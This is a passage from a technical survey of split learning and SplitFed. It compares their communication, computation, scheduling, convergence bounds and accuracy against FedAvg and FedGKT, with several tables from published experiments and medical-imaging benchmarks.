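| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| AlexNet | HAM10000 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| AlexNet | Fashion-MNIST | 89.7 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 90.5 |
| AlexNet | MNIST | 98.7 | 95.1 | 96.9 | 92.0 | 98.8 |
| LeNet | Fashion-MNIST | 91.9 | 90.4 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 92.7 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 69.4 | 62.7 | 62.6 | 63.8 | 72.1 |

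With ResNet-18, all the methods came close to pooled training. With the other networks, FedAvg was usually ahead, and on CIFAR-10 it beat version 1 by almost seven points. Thapa and colleagues suggest that FedAvg benefits from averaging the full model, but version 1 also averages both halves. If the two methods average at the same times with the same settings, they should produce the same model, so the gap probably comes from how the researchers ran the training. In a separate test with VGG16, a larger network, the relay and both versions of SplitFed failed to learn CIFAR-10 at all, while FedAvg reached about 67%.

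With several clients, SplitFed was four to six times faster per pass than the relay, and about as fast as FedAvg or faster. With a single client, it was slightly slower than either. Thapa and colleagues timed these runs with up to 20 clients on a computing cluster, where each machine had a data-centre graphics card and was connected to the others by a very fast network. Clinics with ordinary connections would spend far more of their time sending smashed data.

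### How much each client sends

Thapa and colleagues also give formulas for the cost of one round in which every client goes through its data once. They use these symbols:

- |W| is the number of parameters in the whole network.
- β is the fraction of those parameters that a client holds.
- K is the number of clients.
- p is the total number of training examples.
- q is the number of values in the smashed data for one example.

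Each client then sends and receives, in total,

FedAvg: 2|W|

Relay and SplitFed: (2p/K) · q + 2β|W|.

A FedAvg client downloads the model and uploads it after training. In split training, a client with p/K examples sends q values for each and receives a gradient of the same size. It also downloads and uploads its front layers.

Take |W| = 11 million, β = 0.013 and q = 65,536. These values roughly describe a ResNet-18 for photographs the size of those in CIFAR-10, cut after its first group of layers, where 64 filters each produce a 32-by-32 grid. The smashed data for one photograph is 21 times as large as the photograph. Splitting sends less than FedAvg only if

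p/K < (1 − β)|W| / q = 10,857,000 / 65,536 ≈ 166.

A client with 166 or more examples would send less with FedAvg. If 50,000 images were spread evenly across clients, splitting would reduce traffic only with 302 clients or more.

The formulas assume one pass over the data between rounds of averaging. A FedAvg client can make several passes and still exchange the model only once, but a split client needs a gradient from the server for every batch of every pass. (Later methods remove the returned gradient.) With E passes, the smashed-data term grows to 2E(p/K)q, and the break-even point falls to 166/E. The table's figures are in millions of values per client per round.

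| Examples per client | FedAvg, any number of passes | SplitFed, one pass | SplitFed, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 22.0 | 4.6 | 21.9 |
| 100 | 22.0 | 13.4 | 65.8 |
| 165 | 22.0 | 21.9 | 108.4 |
| 1,000 | 22.0 | 131.4 | 655.6 |

FedAvg's extra passes help only if client drift does not cancel their progress, so its advantage in a real federation may be smaller than in the table.

Cutting the network at a later layer reduces the traffic. *MergeSFL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cuts VGG16 after its 13 convolutional layers. The whole network takes up 321 MB, the client's part 56 MB, and the smashed data for 64 images about 3 MB. A FedAvg client would transfer 642 MB per round, and a split client 112 MB plus 6 MB per batch, so splitting transfers less for up to 88 batches per round, or about 5,600 images. But the convolutional layers account for nearly all of VGG16's arithmetic, so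 this cut doesn't save the client much computation.

### The time formulas

For the length of a round, let R be the number of values a client can transfer per second, T the time to compute one pass over all p examples, and A the time to average a full model:

- FedAvg: T + 2|W|/R + A
- Relay: T + 2pq/R + 2βK|W|/R
- SplitFed version 1: T + 2pq/(KR) + 2β|W|/R + A
- SplitFed version 2: T + 2pq/(KR) + 2β|W|/R + A/2

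Suppose each of 100 clients holds 100 examples and transfers a million values (4 MB) per second. With the same network as before, the transfers take 1,339 seconds in the relay, 13.4 seconds in SplitFed and 22 seconds in FedAvg.

The formulas leave out two important sources of delay. They assume that the server can receive from every client at full speed, which here means 400 MB per second. They also use the same computing time T for every method, as if the main server could process any number of clients' batches without slowing down. This is why version 2 comes out fastest, even though its server processes clients one after another.

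### Computation and memory on the client

Splitting can take most of the computation off a client. Frohlich, Vlaar and Thamsen (2026), in *Could Model Partitioning Make Federated Learning More Sustainable?*, measured the energy a client's graphics card used while training on CIFAR-10. An early cut reduced it by 58% for a 50-layer ResNet, 68% for a 101-layer ResNet and 76% for a 152-layer ResNet. For VGG networks with 11 and 19 layers, cutting reduced energy use by at most 7% and 19%, respectively.

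For the ResNets, the server's graphics card used at most about as much extra energy as the client's card saved. The measurements leave out the energy used by the network connection, and the researchers estimate that a cut after the first block sent 150 to 400 times as much data as federated training, while the latest cuts sent 1 to 2.5 times as much. The test also had only one client, whose graphics card was more powerful than most hospitals would have.

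A client can take part only if it has enough memory for training. In simulations with small devices, *GQ-FSL* (2026) found that training a whole network locally exceeded the on-chip memory of the weakest devices, even with low-precision numbers. Syfullah and Khalil's clients needed about a sixth as much memory with a split network as with a whole one. The number of parameters a client holds is a poor guide to how much memory it needs, because training also has to store the outputs of every layer the client runs. Liao and colleagues' client holds only 17% of VGG16's parameters, but it has to store the outputs of all 13 convolutional layers.

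### The load on the server

In version 1, the main server's memory use grows with every client that joins. The back layers in the ResNet-18 example take up 43 MB, so copies for 120 clients need 5.2 GB before the server stores any smashed data. With a billion parameters, the copies would need about 475 GB. According to *CycleSL* (Wang, Bozkir and Kasneci, 2025), version 1 needs server resources in proportion to the number of clients but keeps waiting time constant, while version 2 needs constant server resources but has a waiting time that grows with the number of clients.

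*Efficient Resource Optimization for Split Federated Learning* (2026) turns this into a formula for a server with one shared set of back layers. Let aᵢ be the time client i needs for its forward pass and upload, sᵢ the server's time for that client's data, and bᵢ the client's time for the download and backward pass. A round takes

maxᵢ aᵢ + Σᵢ sᵢ + maxᵢ bᵢ.

The clients' times overlap, so only the slowest client's time counts toward the length of a round, but the server's times add up. If each client needs three seconds before the server's step and two after it, and the server needs one second per client, a round takes 15 seconds with ten clients and 105 seconds with 100.

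Separate copies remove this problem only if the server has enough processors to run them all at once. *DynSL* tested version 1 with simulated clients that sent data at the speed of real small computers, while a real server did the offloaded work. The table shows seconds per pass over the data for EfficientNet, an image classifier.

| Clients | 3 layers on the client | 5 layers | 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
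| 10 with graphics processors | 68.8 | 55.4 | 93.3 |
| 30, of which 10 with graphics processors | 155.0 | 126.4 | 193.5 |
| 100 without graphics processors | 505.8 | 350.6 | 207.9 |

The 100 weakest computers finished more than twice as fast when they kept seven layers instead of three. This gave them more work, but with three layers they all had to wait for the server.

### Waiting for slow clients

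One slow client can hold up all the others. Suppose four clients need 2, 2, 3 and 20 seconds before the server step and 1, 1, 2 and 12 seconds after it, and the server spends one second on each client. The round takes 20 + 4 + 12 = 36 seconds. Without the last client, it would take eight seconds. But if that client is a small rural hospital, leaving it out also removes its patients from the training data.

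Liao and colleagues give slower devices less work instead. In MergeSFL, the fastest device gets the largest batch, and the others get batches in proportion to their speed. If the fastest device takes 10 milliseconds to process and send one image and gets a batch of 64, a device that takes 40 milliseconds per image gets a batch of 16, so both finish in 640 milliseconds.

Small batches from clients with skewed data would give the server's layers a distorted sample, so MergeSFL also merges the smashed data. The server picks clients whose combined batches come close to the overall mix of classes, joins their smashed data into one large batch, and trains a single set of back layers on it. It then splits the gradient and returns each client's part. To choose clients, the server has to know their class mixes, so even clients that keep their labels private have to report these proportions. For a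 hospital, this could reveal how common each diagnosis is.

Liao and colleagues tested MergeSFL on 80 small Jetson computers connected by Wi-Fi at 1 to 30 megabits per second. The fastest could train about 100 times as fast as the slowest. When the data were evenly spread, MergeSFL trained VGG16 on photographs 4.14 times as fast as FedAvg and 1.39 times as fast as an earlier split method that also adjusted batch sizes. On motion-sensor data with very uneven classes (α = 0.1 over the classes), it reached 86.8% accuracy in 1,484 seconds, while FedAvg reached 72.8% in 4,745 seconds. The average wait per round fell from 6.1 to 1.2 seconds.

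MergeSFL also reduced traffic, transferring 1,229 MB to reach 87% accuracy on spoken commands, compared with 4,036 MB for FedAvg. Tests on CIFAR-10 that removed one part of the method at a time showed that adjusting the batch sizes made training about 2.2 times as fast, while merging raised the final accuracy by about 29% on skewed data.

In *Towards Straggler-Resilient Split Federated Learning*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the server update its layers several times per client round while it waits for clients. They show mathematically that the number of rounds can fall in proportion to the number of server updates per round.

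### Scheduling the server's work

When several servers share the work, someone has to decide which server handles each client and in what order. Ganian, Mc Inerney and Tsigkari (2026), in *Makespan Minimization in Split Learning*, studied this for version 1 with U-shaped networks. Each batch consists of five tasks in a fixed order:

1. The client runs its first layers.
2. The server runs the middle layers forwards.
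3. The client runs its last layers, computes the loss and starts the backward pass.
4. The server runs the middle layers backwards.
5. The client finishes the backward pass.

The aim is to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last client finishes. The order in which the server handles clients matters even when there are only two. Suppose the server needs two seconds for each client's fourth task, and the clients then need ten seconds and one second for their fifth. The round ends after 12 seconds if the server handles the slow client first, and after 14 if it handles the fast one first.

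Assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast algorithm can always find a plan within 1.5 times the shortest possible time, even if all clients need the same amount of server memory. For that case, Ganian and colleagues give an algorithm whose plans never take more than five times the shortest time. If clients need different amounts of memory, then under the same assumption no fast algorithm can always determine even whether they all fit on the servers.

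EquiD, their method for the harder case, does much better in practice than these limits suggest. It divides the total work evenly among the servers, and each server gives priority to the clients with the most work left to do on their own machines. In 12 small tests with 8 to 15 clients, EquiD took at most 0.03 seconds to find a plan, while an exact solver took between 43 and 683 seconds. All but one of EquiD's plans were within 8% of the shortest time, and the other was 20% longer. In the most varied settings, an earlier method that served clients in order of arrival took 70% to 118% longer than EquiD.

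Ganian and colleagues calculated these times from measurements of real devices, but did not run the schedules on them. They also assumed that each task's duration is known in advance. The schedule would no longer hold if a laptop started another program or a phone moved away from its router.

### A deployment on 24 devices

*DynSL* replaces the fixed plan with one that changes during training. Every client starts with the fewest layers allowed. The server measures how fast each device computes and transfers data, and recalculates the best cut for each client every eight seconds. If a new arrangement would save more than eight seconds, the server and clients move layers between them in the middle of a pass.

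Its researchers ran it on 24 small computers of six types, including eight Orange Pi boards without graphics processors. They slowed one Orange Pi's connection five seconds into each pass. The table shows how many seconds all 24 devices then took to finish a pass with ResNet-18, using version 1's separate copies.

| Method | Normal connection | 50 megabits per second | 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
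| SplitFed, early cut | 148.5 | 255.7 | 979.1 |
| SplitFed, middle cut | 151.6 | 205.6 | 566.2 |
| SplitFed, late cut | 217.4 | 213.6 | 381.9 |
| DynSL | 119.9 | 211.2 | 322.4 |

With an early cut, one bad connection made everyone's training more than six times slower. The late cut was the slowest on a normal connection, but a bad connection slowed it the least because its messages are smaller. DynSL was fastest in the first and last columns and close to the best fixed cut in the middle one.

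In another test, the researchers lowered the clock speed of one device during training. DynSL's time per pass for EfficientNet stayed at about 62 seconds, while a variant that kept its initial cuts slowed from 58 to 110 seconds.

With one shared set of back layers, as in version 2, DynSL reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 33 minutes, compared with 60 for the fastest fixed cut. Its passes were shorter, and it also needed fewer of them (17 instead of 24), for reasons its researchers have not yet explained. Separate copies of the back layers learned more slowly at first but reached the highest final accuracy, 87.6%, compared with 84.1% to 84.9% for version 2.

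The fastest cut may leave a client with very few layers, which makes its inputs easier to reconstruct. DynSL therefore lets each client set a minimum number of layers to keep. The client still has to decide what minimum is safe, and SDAR's results suggest that even holding most of the layers may not be enough to protect its inputs.

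## Split training when clients' data differ

Thapa and colleagues gave every client an equal random share of each dataset, so the order in which the server handled the clients hardly mattered. But hospitals with different patients and scanners send the server very different batches. The effect of these differences depends on which layers the clients train in turn and which layers the servers average.

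| Arrangement | Client's layers | Server's layers |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | One set, which trains on one client after another | One set, which trains on one client after another |
| SplitFed version 1 | A copy per client, which drifts until the fed server averages the copies | A copy per client, which drifts until the main server averages the copies |
| SplitFed version 2 | A copy per client, which drifts until the fed server averages the copies | One set, which trains on batches from one client after another |

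A network that trains on several datasets in turn tends to get worse at the earlier ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting can affect the whole network in a relay, but only the server's layers in version 2, where client drift affects the clients' layers.

### Taking turns or averaging

*Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Li and Lyu, 2023) compares FedAvg with a relay in which clients pass a whole model from one to the next. Splitting a network does not change its gradients, so the results for the relay also hold for split learning, and those for FedAvg also hold for SplitFed version 1.

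They simulated pairs of clients that train a model with a single parameter w. In a mild case, the clients' losses are ½w² + w and ½w² − w, which are lowest at w = −1 and w = 1. In an extreme case, the losses are w² + w, which is lowest at −0.5, and −w, which keeps falling as w grows. Both pairs have the same average loss, ½w², so the best shared model is always w = 0. Suppose each client takes ten steps per round at a learning rate of 0.1, and the relay visits the two clients in random order. After many rounds, w ends up here:

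| Case | FedAvg | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | 0.37 to 0.48 away from 0, on the side of the client that trained last |
| Extreme | 0.62 | −0.38 to −0.27, or 0.51 to 0.62, depending on who trained last |

In the mild case, the clients' errors are equal in size and opposite in direction, so averaging cancels them. In the extreme case, some error remains after averaging, and FedAvg settles at a point that the relay never goes beyond.

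Li and Lyu also prove upper bounds on the remaining error, meaning how far the loss still is from its minimum after R rounds. The simplest bounds are for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least μ everywhere. They depend on these quantities:

- M is the number of clients, and K is the number of steps each client takes per round.
- L measures smoothness. The gradient never changes by more than L times the distance the parameters move.
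- σ² is the variance of the gradient from one random batch.
- ζ² measures heterogeneity. It is the average squared length of the clients' own gradients at the best shared model, and it is zero if that model is also best for every client.
- D is the distance from the starting model to the best one.

Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the error is at most the sum of four terms:

| Source of error | FedAvg | Relay |
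|---|---|---|
| Random batches | σ² / (μMKR) | σ² / (μMKR) |
| Random batches, amplified by local training | Lσ² / (μ²KR²) | Lσ² / (μ²MKR²) |
| Differences between clients | Lζ² / (μ²R²) | Lζ² / (μ²MR²) |
| Distance from the start | μD² · exp(−μR/L) | μD² · exp(−μR/L) |

The relay's two middle terms are M times smaller. In one round, the relay makes M times as many updates in a row as a FedAvg client, so it can take smaller steps and drift less for the same progress. In experiments with a neural network, the best learning rate was lower for the relay than for FedAvg, and it fell further when the data were more skewed. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the advantage shrinks to a factor of the cube root of M, or about 2.2 for ten clients.

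More local steps reduce the error from random batches but not the error from differences between clients. With ten clients, 100 rounds, L = 10 and μ = σ² = ζ² = 1, the relay's two errors are equal at K = 10 local steps. Beyond that, extra steps add computation with little benefit.

These comparisons are based on the number of training rounds. A relay round takes far longer than a parallel one, so a smaller error after the same number of rounds does not necessarily mean a better model after the same amount of time.

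### Where the bounds and the experiments disagree

According to the bounds, the relay should do better than FedAvg however much the clients differ, but the mild example contradicts this. The discrepancy comes from the measure of heterogeneity, ζ², which depends on the size of the clients' gradients but not on whether their errors cancel. In both examples the gradients at w = 0 are 1 and −1, so ζ² = 1, although FedAvg reaches the right answer in only one. Li and Lyu acknowledge that their bounds underestimate FedAvg when the differences are moderate.

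They then trained image classifiers with 500 clients on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on CINIC-10, a larger set with the same ten classes. In each round, ten clients took 20 local steps each. The table shows test accuracy in percent after 4,000 rounds.

| Dataset and network | FedAvg, one class per client | Relay, one class | FedAvg, two classes | Relay, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | 62.00 | 72.61 | 78.88 | 82.18 |
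| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.58 | 76.97 | 82.27 | 84.90 |
| CINIC-10, VGG-9 | 45.98 | 58.71 | 53.41 | 59.78 |

The relay's lead is large when each client has a single class, but on CIFAR-10 it almost disappears when each has two. In the first version of their paper, Li and Lyu found FedAvg ahead on Fashion-MNIST with two classes per client, by 83.6% to 76.6%.

That first version also reported a much wider gap on CIFAR-10 with one class per client, where FedAvg scored 10%, no better than guessing, and the relay scored 80.6%. For the later experiments, Li and Lyu used a different network, limited the size of the gradients and searched for the best learning rate for each method. So some of the original gap probably came from how they had trained FedAvg.

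The bounds also never get worse as K grows, but in the experiments the relay's accuracy rose when the number of local steps went from one to five and fell when it went from five to ten. Li and Lyu suspect forgetting, which the bounds do not model separately.

### Bounds for SplitFed

SplitFed is harder to analyse because the client's and server's layers can follow different schedules. *Convergence Analysis of Split Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that, for an L-smooth loss, the remaining error is at most L/2 times the squared distance to the best model. That squared distance is the sum of a client part and a server part, so the paper bounds each separately. In both versions of SplitFed, the error after R training rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/R for strongly convex losses and 1/∛R for general convex ones.

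Besides smoothness and limited batch noise, the convex results assume a fixed limit on the expected squared length of every batch gradient. This is a strong assumption. Even the simple loss ½w² meets it only if training stays within a fixed region, because its gradient, w, can grow without limit.

For non-convex losses, Han and colleagues assume instead that no client's gradient ever differs from the global one by more than ε. With M clients of equal size and a constant learning rate η, their bounds on the average squared length of the global gradient become

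Version 1: 4Δ / (ηKR) + 16LKη(σ² + ε²)

Version 2: 4Δ / (ηKR) + 8(M² + 1)LKη(σ² + ε²),

where Δ is how far the starting loss is above its minimum. The first term falls with more rounds. The second does not, so long training needs a smaller learning rate, and it grows with both heterogeneity and the number of local steps.

With ten clients, version 2's second term is about 50 times as large as version 1's. Han and colleagues call the two sets of results very similar because they have the same form and shrink at the same rate. But in their experiments on CIFAR-10 with very skewed data (α = 0.1), version 2 tended to beat both FedAvg and the relay, and its lead grew as the number of clients rose from 10 to 100. With milder skew (α = 0.5), SplitFed and FedAvg were about equal and the relay trailed. Han and colleagues think version 2 succeeds because it is a compromise that drifts less than FedAvg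 and forgets less than the relay. Their bounds do not capture this advantage, and the researchers suggest that tighter ones might.

In the experiments, training was less stable and less accurate when clients participated less often. If a client takes part in a round with probability q, the fed server divides its update by q to keep the average unbiased, and the bounds for convex objectives gain a term proportional to 1/q. A phone that joins one round in five contributes five times as much to this term as one that always joins.

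### Where to cut for accuracy

Moving the cut should not change version 1's accuracy, because version 1 amounts to FedAvg. *The Impact of Cut Layer Selection in Split Federated Learning* (Dachille, Huang and Liu, 2025) proves a bound for version 1 that does not depend on the cut, and tests both versions with ResNets cut after each of their four blocks. Most tests had 100 clients, but the Tiny ImageNet test had ten. The table gives accuracy in percent at α = 0.1, except for HAM10000, the set of skin photographs, which was not divided this way because its classes are already uneven. Uneven class totals do not by themselves make clients differ, so the HAM10000 row is a weaker test.

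| Dataset | FedAvg | Version 1, all cuts | Version 2, block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 77.4 | 77.9–78.4 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.6 | 64.5–66.4 | 67.6 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.6 | 39.8–41.2 | 52.4 | 45.9 | 42.4 | 43.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.3 | 12.8–13.9 | 30.1 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 26.4 |

Version 1's results barely changed with the position of the cut. Version 2 did best with the earliest cut on three of the four datasets. Dachille and colleagues explain that, with an early cut, the server trains most of the network on batches from every client, which comes close to pooled training. But the earliest cut also makes the inputs easiest to reconstruct, since a cut at the input itself would have the clients send their raw data.

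The comparison with FedAvg is less reliable than the comparison between cuts. Version 1 and FedAvg should produce the same model, but on Tiny ImageNet they differ by about 15 points, probably mostly because Dachille and colleagues trained SplitFed with Adam and FedAvg with plain gradient descent. That gap is larger than version 2's lead over FedAvg in any row. Both versions of SplitFed used Adam, so version 2's lead of about 12 points over version 1 on CIFAR-100 is better evidence that a shared set of server layers helps.

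Han and colleagues had found the opposite effect of the cut, with both versions becoming more accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when clients held more layers. They link this to less variable client gradients, and so less drift. That cannot explain the result for version 1, because they averaged both halves of the model together, so something else in the training must have differed between cuts.

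The two studies, which share two researchers, both found the latest cut best for version 2 on skewed CIFAR-10. In Dachille and colleagues' experiments there, the earlier cuts had standard deviations between runs of 4 to 12 points, compared with 0.6 for the latest. The studies disagree on CIFAR-100, but Han and colleagues used ten clients, a smaller network and a learning rate ten times as high. The best cut for accuracy therefore has to be found by testing on each new task.

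### Chest X-rays from five sources

Artificial splits change only which classes a client holds, but hospitals also differ in their scanners, patients and ways of taking images. In *Comparison of Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare*, Gawali, C S and colleagues (2020) used chest X-rays from five sources, three private and two public, and treated each source as one client. Radiologists labelled the images as suspected tuberculosis or not. Each client had between 880 and 3,772 training images, half of them positive, and 500 test images, 10% of them positive.

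Gawali and colleagues suspected that the server's layers forget what they learned from earlier hospitals, and tried two remedies. In the first, the clients take turns after every batch instead of after a full pass over their data. In the second, called SplitFed version 3, each client permanently keeps its own front layers, and the server averages the updates to its layers across the clients.

The table compares the methods in the variant where the server receives the labels. The ranking score is the chance that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision reflects how many of the flagged images are positive, and guessing gives about 0.1 here.

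| Method | Ranking score, DenseNet | Average precision, DenseNet | Ranking score, U-Net | Average precision, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.957 | 0.763 | 0.957 | 0.809 |
| FedAvg | 0.911 | 0.652 | 0.942 | 0.746 |
| Split learning, a full pass per turn | 0.893 | 0.529 | 0.928 | 0.721 |
| Split learning, one batch per turn | 0.902 | 0.611 | 0.938 | 0.732 |
| SplitFed version 2 | 0.863 | 0.501 | 0.915 | 0.707 |
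| SplitFed version 3 | 0.918 | 0.616 | 0.932 | 0.725 |

No method matched pooled training. Taking turns after every batch helped with both networks, and version 3 beat version 2 throughout. With DenseNet, the best distributed method was a U-shaped network with one batch per turn, which reached a ranking score of 0.935 and an average precision of 0.710. With U-Net, FedAvg beat every split method on both measures. FedAvg also sent much less data, 0.13 GB per pass with DenseNet compared with at least 14.9 GB for the split methods.

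Version 2 did worst in Gawali and colleagues' tests but best in Dachille and colleagues', probably because the servers switched between clients at different rates. Gawali and colleagues' server worked through one client's data before moving to the next, so its layers trained on long runs of data from a single hospital. In Dachille and colleagues' tests, and in Han and colleagues', the server took one batch from each client at every step.

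Even when hospitals take turns after every batch, differences in their size still leave runs of consecutive batches from one hospital. With batches of 64, the largest hospital has 59 batches and the next largest has 29, so the last 30 batches of every pass come from the largest.

### Masks in place of weights

MergeSFL avoids long runs by joining the smashed data of several clients into one batch. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking*, do the same on the server and also change what the clients learn. In their system, PM-SFL, the weights of the client's layers keep their starting values, and training only decides which of them to switch off:

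1. For each weight, the client stores a probability θ of using it.
2. Before each batch, the client draws a random mask, with a 1 for every weight it will use and a 0 for every other. It runs the batch through the masked layers and sends the smashed data to the server.
3. The client uses the server's gradient to adjust the probabilities.
4. At the end of the round, the client draws one more mask and uploads it. The server averages the masks to get the new shared probabilities.

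If five clients send 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0 for a weight, its new probability is their average, 0.6. Each client uploads one bit per weight instead of the usual 32. The random draws add some error, but the average is correct in expectation, and with ten clients its standard deviation is at most 0.16.

PM-SFL handles differences in clients' data by having each client keep private some of the probabilities that determine which weights it uses. The candidates are those that cross 0.5 during local training. For example, if a client's training lowers a shared probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the group tends to use that weight while the client tends to drop it. From these candidates, the client keeps the ones that changed most private, adding a few more as training goes on. The server averages each remaining probability over the clients that still share it.

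The random masks also hide some information from the server, and Wang and colleagues propose them as an alternative to adding noise. In their test on CIFAR-100, adding enough noise to stop a reconstruction attack (ε = 0.1 for the smashed data) lowered accuracy from 51% to 39%. They report that PM-SFL was more accurate than the other methods they tried on images and wireless sensing data, with the largest gains when clients' data and computers differed most. But private masks give each client its own version of the model, so a client can get better results on its own patients even if the shared model does not improve.

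### Twenty methods on medical images

In *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images*, Mao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 20 methods on 22 medical datasets covering 12 organs. They divided each dataset among five simulated clients, either evenly or with a skewed Dirichlet split (α = 0.5), and trained a ResNet-18 with the same settings throughout. The methods include SplitFed, which represents split learning, and FCCL, the clearest example of distillation. In FCCL, clients align their models' outputs on public images and use distillation during local training to retain what they learned from others. The table shows percentage accuracy on three of the tasks, first with even data and then with skewed.

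| Task | Average of all methods | SplitFed | FCCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth cancer | 80.3 → 75.6 | 75.9 → 80.4 | 73.7 → 63.1 |
| Kidney cells | 64.7 → 61.4 | 69.5 → 69.5 | 70.5 → 51.9 |
| Skin disease | 75.7 → 69.6 | 78.5 → 74.7 | 67.8 → 62.9 |

SplitFed was also more accurate than average on skewed scans of the brain, lungs, abdomen and knee, although the skew reduced its accuracy by more than average on the brain and abdomen. On chest X-rays, its accuracy fell from 71.1% to 62.3%, and FedAvg's from 70.1% to 55.7%. SplitFed did worse than average on breast tissue (36.7% against 42.2%) and on grading bowel inflammation (45.7% against 50.9%). Mao and colleagues place SplitAvg, which joins the clients' smashed data much as MergeSFL does, in the weakest group with FCCL. Skewed data lowered SplitAvg's accuracy on mouth cancer from 79.6% to 64.1%, so joining the batches does not reliably solve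 the problem.

One distillation method with one group of settings is weak evidence about distillation in general. All the methods shared a learning rate and batch size, which may suit some better than others. Mao and colleagues also report no pooled baseline, so their results rank the methods but don't show how much accuracy each loses compared with training on pooled data. For some datasets, accuracy is a poor measure. In one set of 33,126 skin photographs, only 584 show malignant lesions, and the best methods scored no higher than the 98.2% a model would get by calling every lesion harmless.

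In the benchmark's privacy test, Mao and colleagues added random noise to the parameters that clients upload, and SplitFed lost little accuracy. At the highest noise level, its accuracy on the skin images was 79.0%, while FedAvg's fell from 77.6% to 66.8%. These results are easy to misread because, by the paper's formula, the noise applies only to parameters. A SplitFed client uploads the parameters of only its own layers, and it sends the smashed data, from which a server can reconstruct images, without noise. In this test ε is also the scale of the noise, so a larger ε means more noise, the reverse of its meaning in differential privacy.

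Neither medical comparison tested its models on data from a hospital that took no part in training. Gawali and colleagues' test images came from the same five sources as the training images. Mao and colleagues held back a fifth of each dataset for testing and divided the data among clients artificially, even when it came from many real centres. In Gawali and colleagues' split learning and SplitFed version 3 models, each hospital ended up with its own front layers, so a new hospital would have to borrow another's or train its own before it could classify scans.

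## FedGKT and local losses: training without waiting for the server's gradient

In ordinary split learning and SplitFed, a client waits for the server's gradient on every batch. A client with 3,200 images in batches of 64 waits 50 times per pass over its data and 10,000 times over 200 passes. If each wait lasts half a second, the client spends about 83 minutes idle, however fast its own computer is. A FedAvg client doesn't have to wait, because it holds a whole network and can compute its own loss. Several systems let split clients compute their own loss too, by attaching a small classifier to their layers.

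### How FedGKT works

FedGKT, which He, Annavaram and Avestimehr (2020) introduced in *Group Knowledge Transfer*, adds distillation to this idea. Each client has a small but complete network, made up of a feature extractor and a classifier. The server has a much larger network that takes the extractor's output as its input. A round has four steps:

1. Each client trains its small network on its own data. After the first round, it also trains the network to match the server's logits for the same images.
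2. The client runs all its images through the network and sends the server the features, logits and label of each one.
3. The server trains its large network on the features and labels, and also to match the clients' logits.
4. The server sends each client the large network's logits for that client's images.

The client communicates with the server once per round and needs no gradient from it. For one image from client k, the two losses are

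L(server) = CE(y, qₛ) + KL(pₖ ‖ pₛ),

L(client) = CE(y, qₖ) + KL(pₛ ‖ pₖ).

Here y is the label, qₛ and qₖ are the server's and the client's probabilities, and pₛ and pₖ are the same probabilities softened with a temperature. The distillation uses the clients' own images, so FedGKT needs no proxy dataset.

Suppose a scan shows pneumonia. The client assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to healthy, pneumonia and fracture, and the server assigns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the client's loss is 0.69 + 0.20 = 0.89, and both terms push the client towards the right answer. The server's loss is 0.22 + 0.23 = 0.46, but the second term pulls the server back towards the client's less certain answer.

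### Accuracy and cost

He and colleagues gave each of 16 clients a ResNet-8 and the server a ResNet-55 or a ResNet-109. Each client's feature extractor was only its first convolutional layer. For the skewed tests, they divided each class among the clients using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, this gave each client between 1,314 and 4,497 images, and several clients had no images of some classes. The table compares test accuracy in percent for the ResNet-55 server with that of FedAvg, where each client trained a ResNet-56.

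| Dataset | Split | FedGKT | FedAvg | ResNet-56, pooled data | ResNet-8, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Even | 92.97 | 92.88 | 93.05 | 78.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Skewed | 86.59 | 86.60 | | |
| CIFAR-100 | Even | 69.57 | 68.09 | 69.73 | 37.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Skewed | 63.76 | 63.78 | | |
| CINIC-10 | Even | 81.51 | 81.62 | 81.66 | 67.72 |
| CINIC-10 | Skewed | 77.80 | 77.85 | | |

FedGKT was about as accurate as FedAvg and far more accurate than the clients' small network trained alone, even on pooled data. In all six skewed settings, including those with the larger networks, the accuracy of FedGKT and FedAvg differed by at most 0.05 points. Repeated runs of a single method usually differ by more than that, and He et al. do not report how much their results varied between runs, so the results do not show which method is better.

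Without distillation, when both sides trained on the labels alone, accuracy stayed low, at around 40% for example, or training diverged. Distillation from the server to the clients always helped, but distillation from the clients to the server helped only sometimes. Adding it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.97% to 90.53% and raised it on CIFAR-100 from 68.44% to 69.57%. The table reports the better version for each dataset.

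The client performed 9 times fewer arithmetic operations and held 54 times fewer parameters than with a ResNet-56. Compared with a ResNet-110, it performed 17 times fewer operations and held 105 times fewer parameters. On an ordinary desktop processor, a batch of 64 images took 30 milliseconds, compared with 950 for the ResNet-110. As with split networks, memory use probably falls by a smaller factor than the parameter count.

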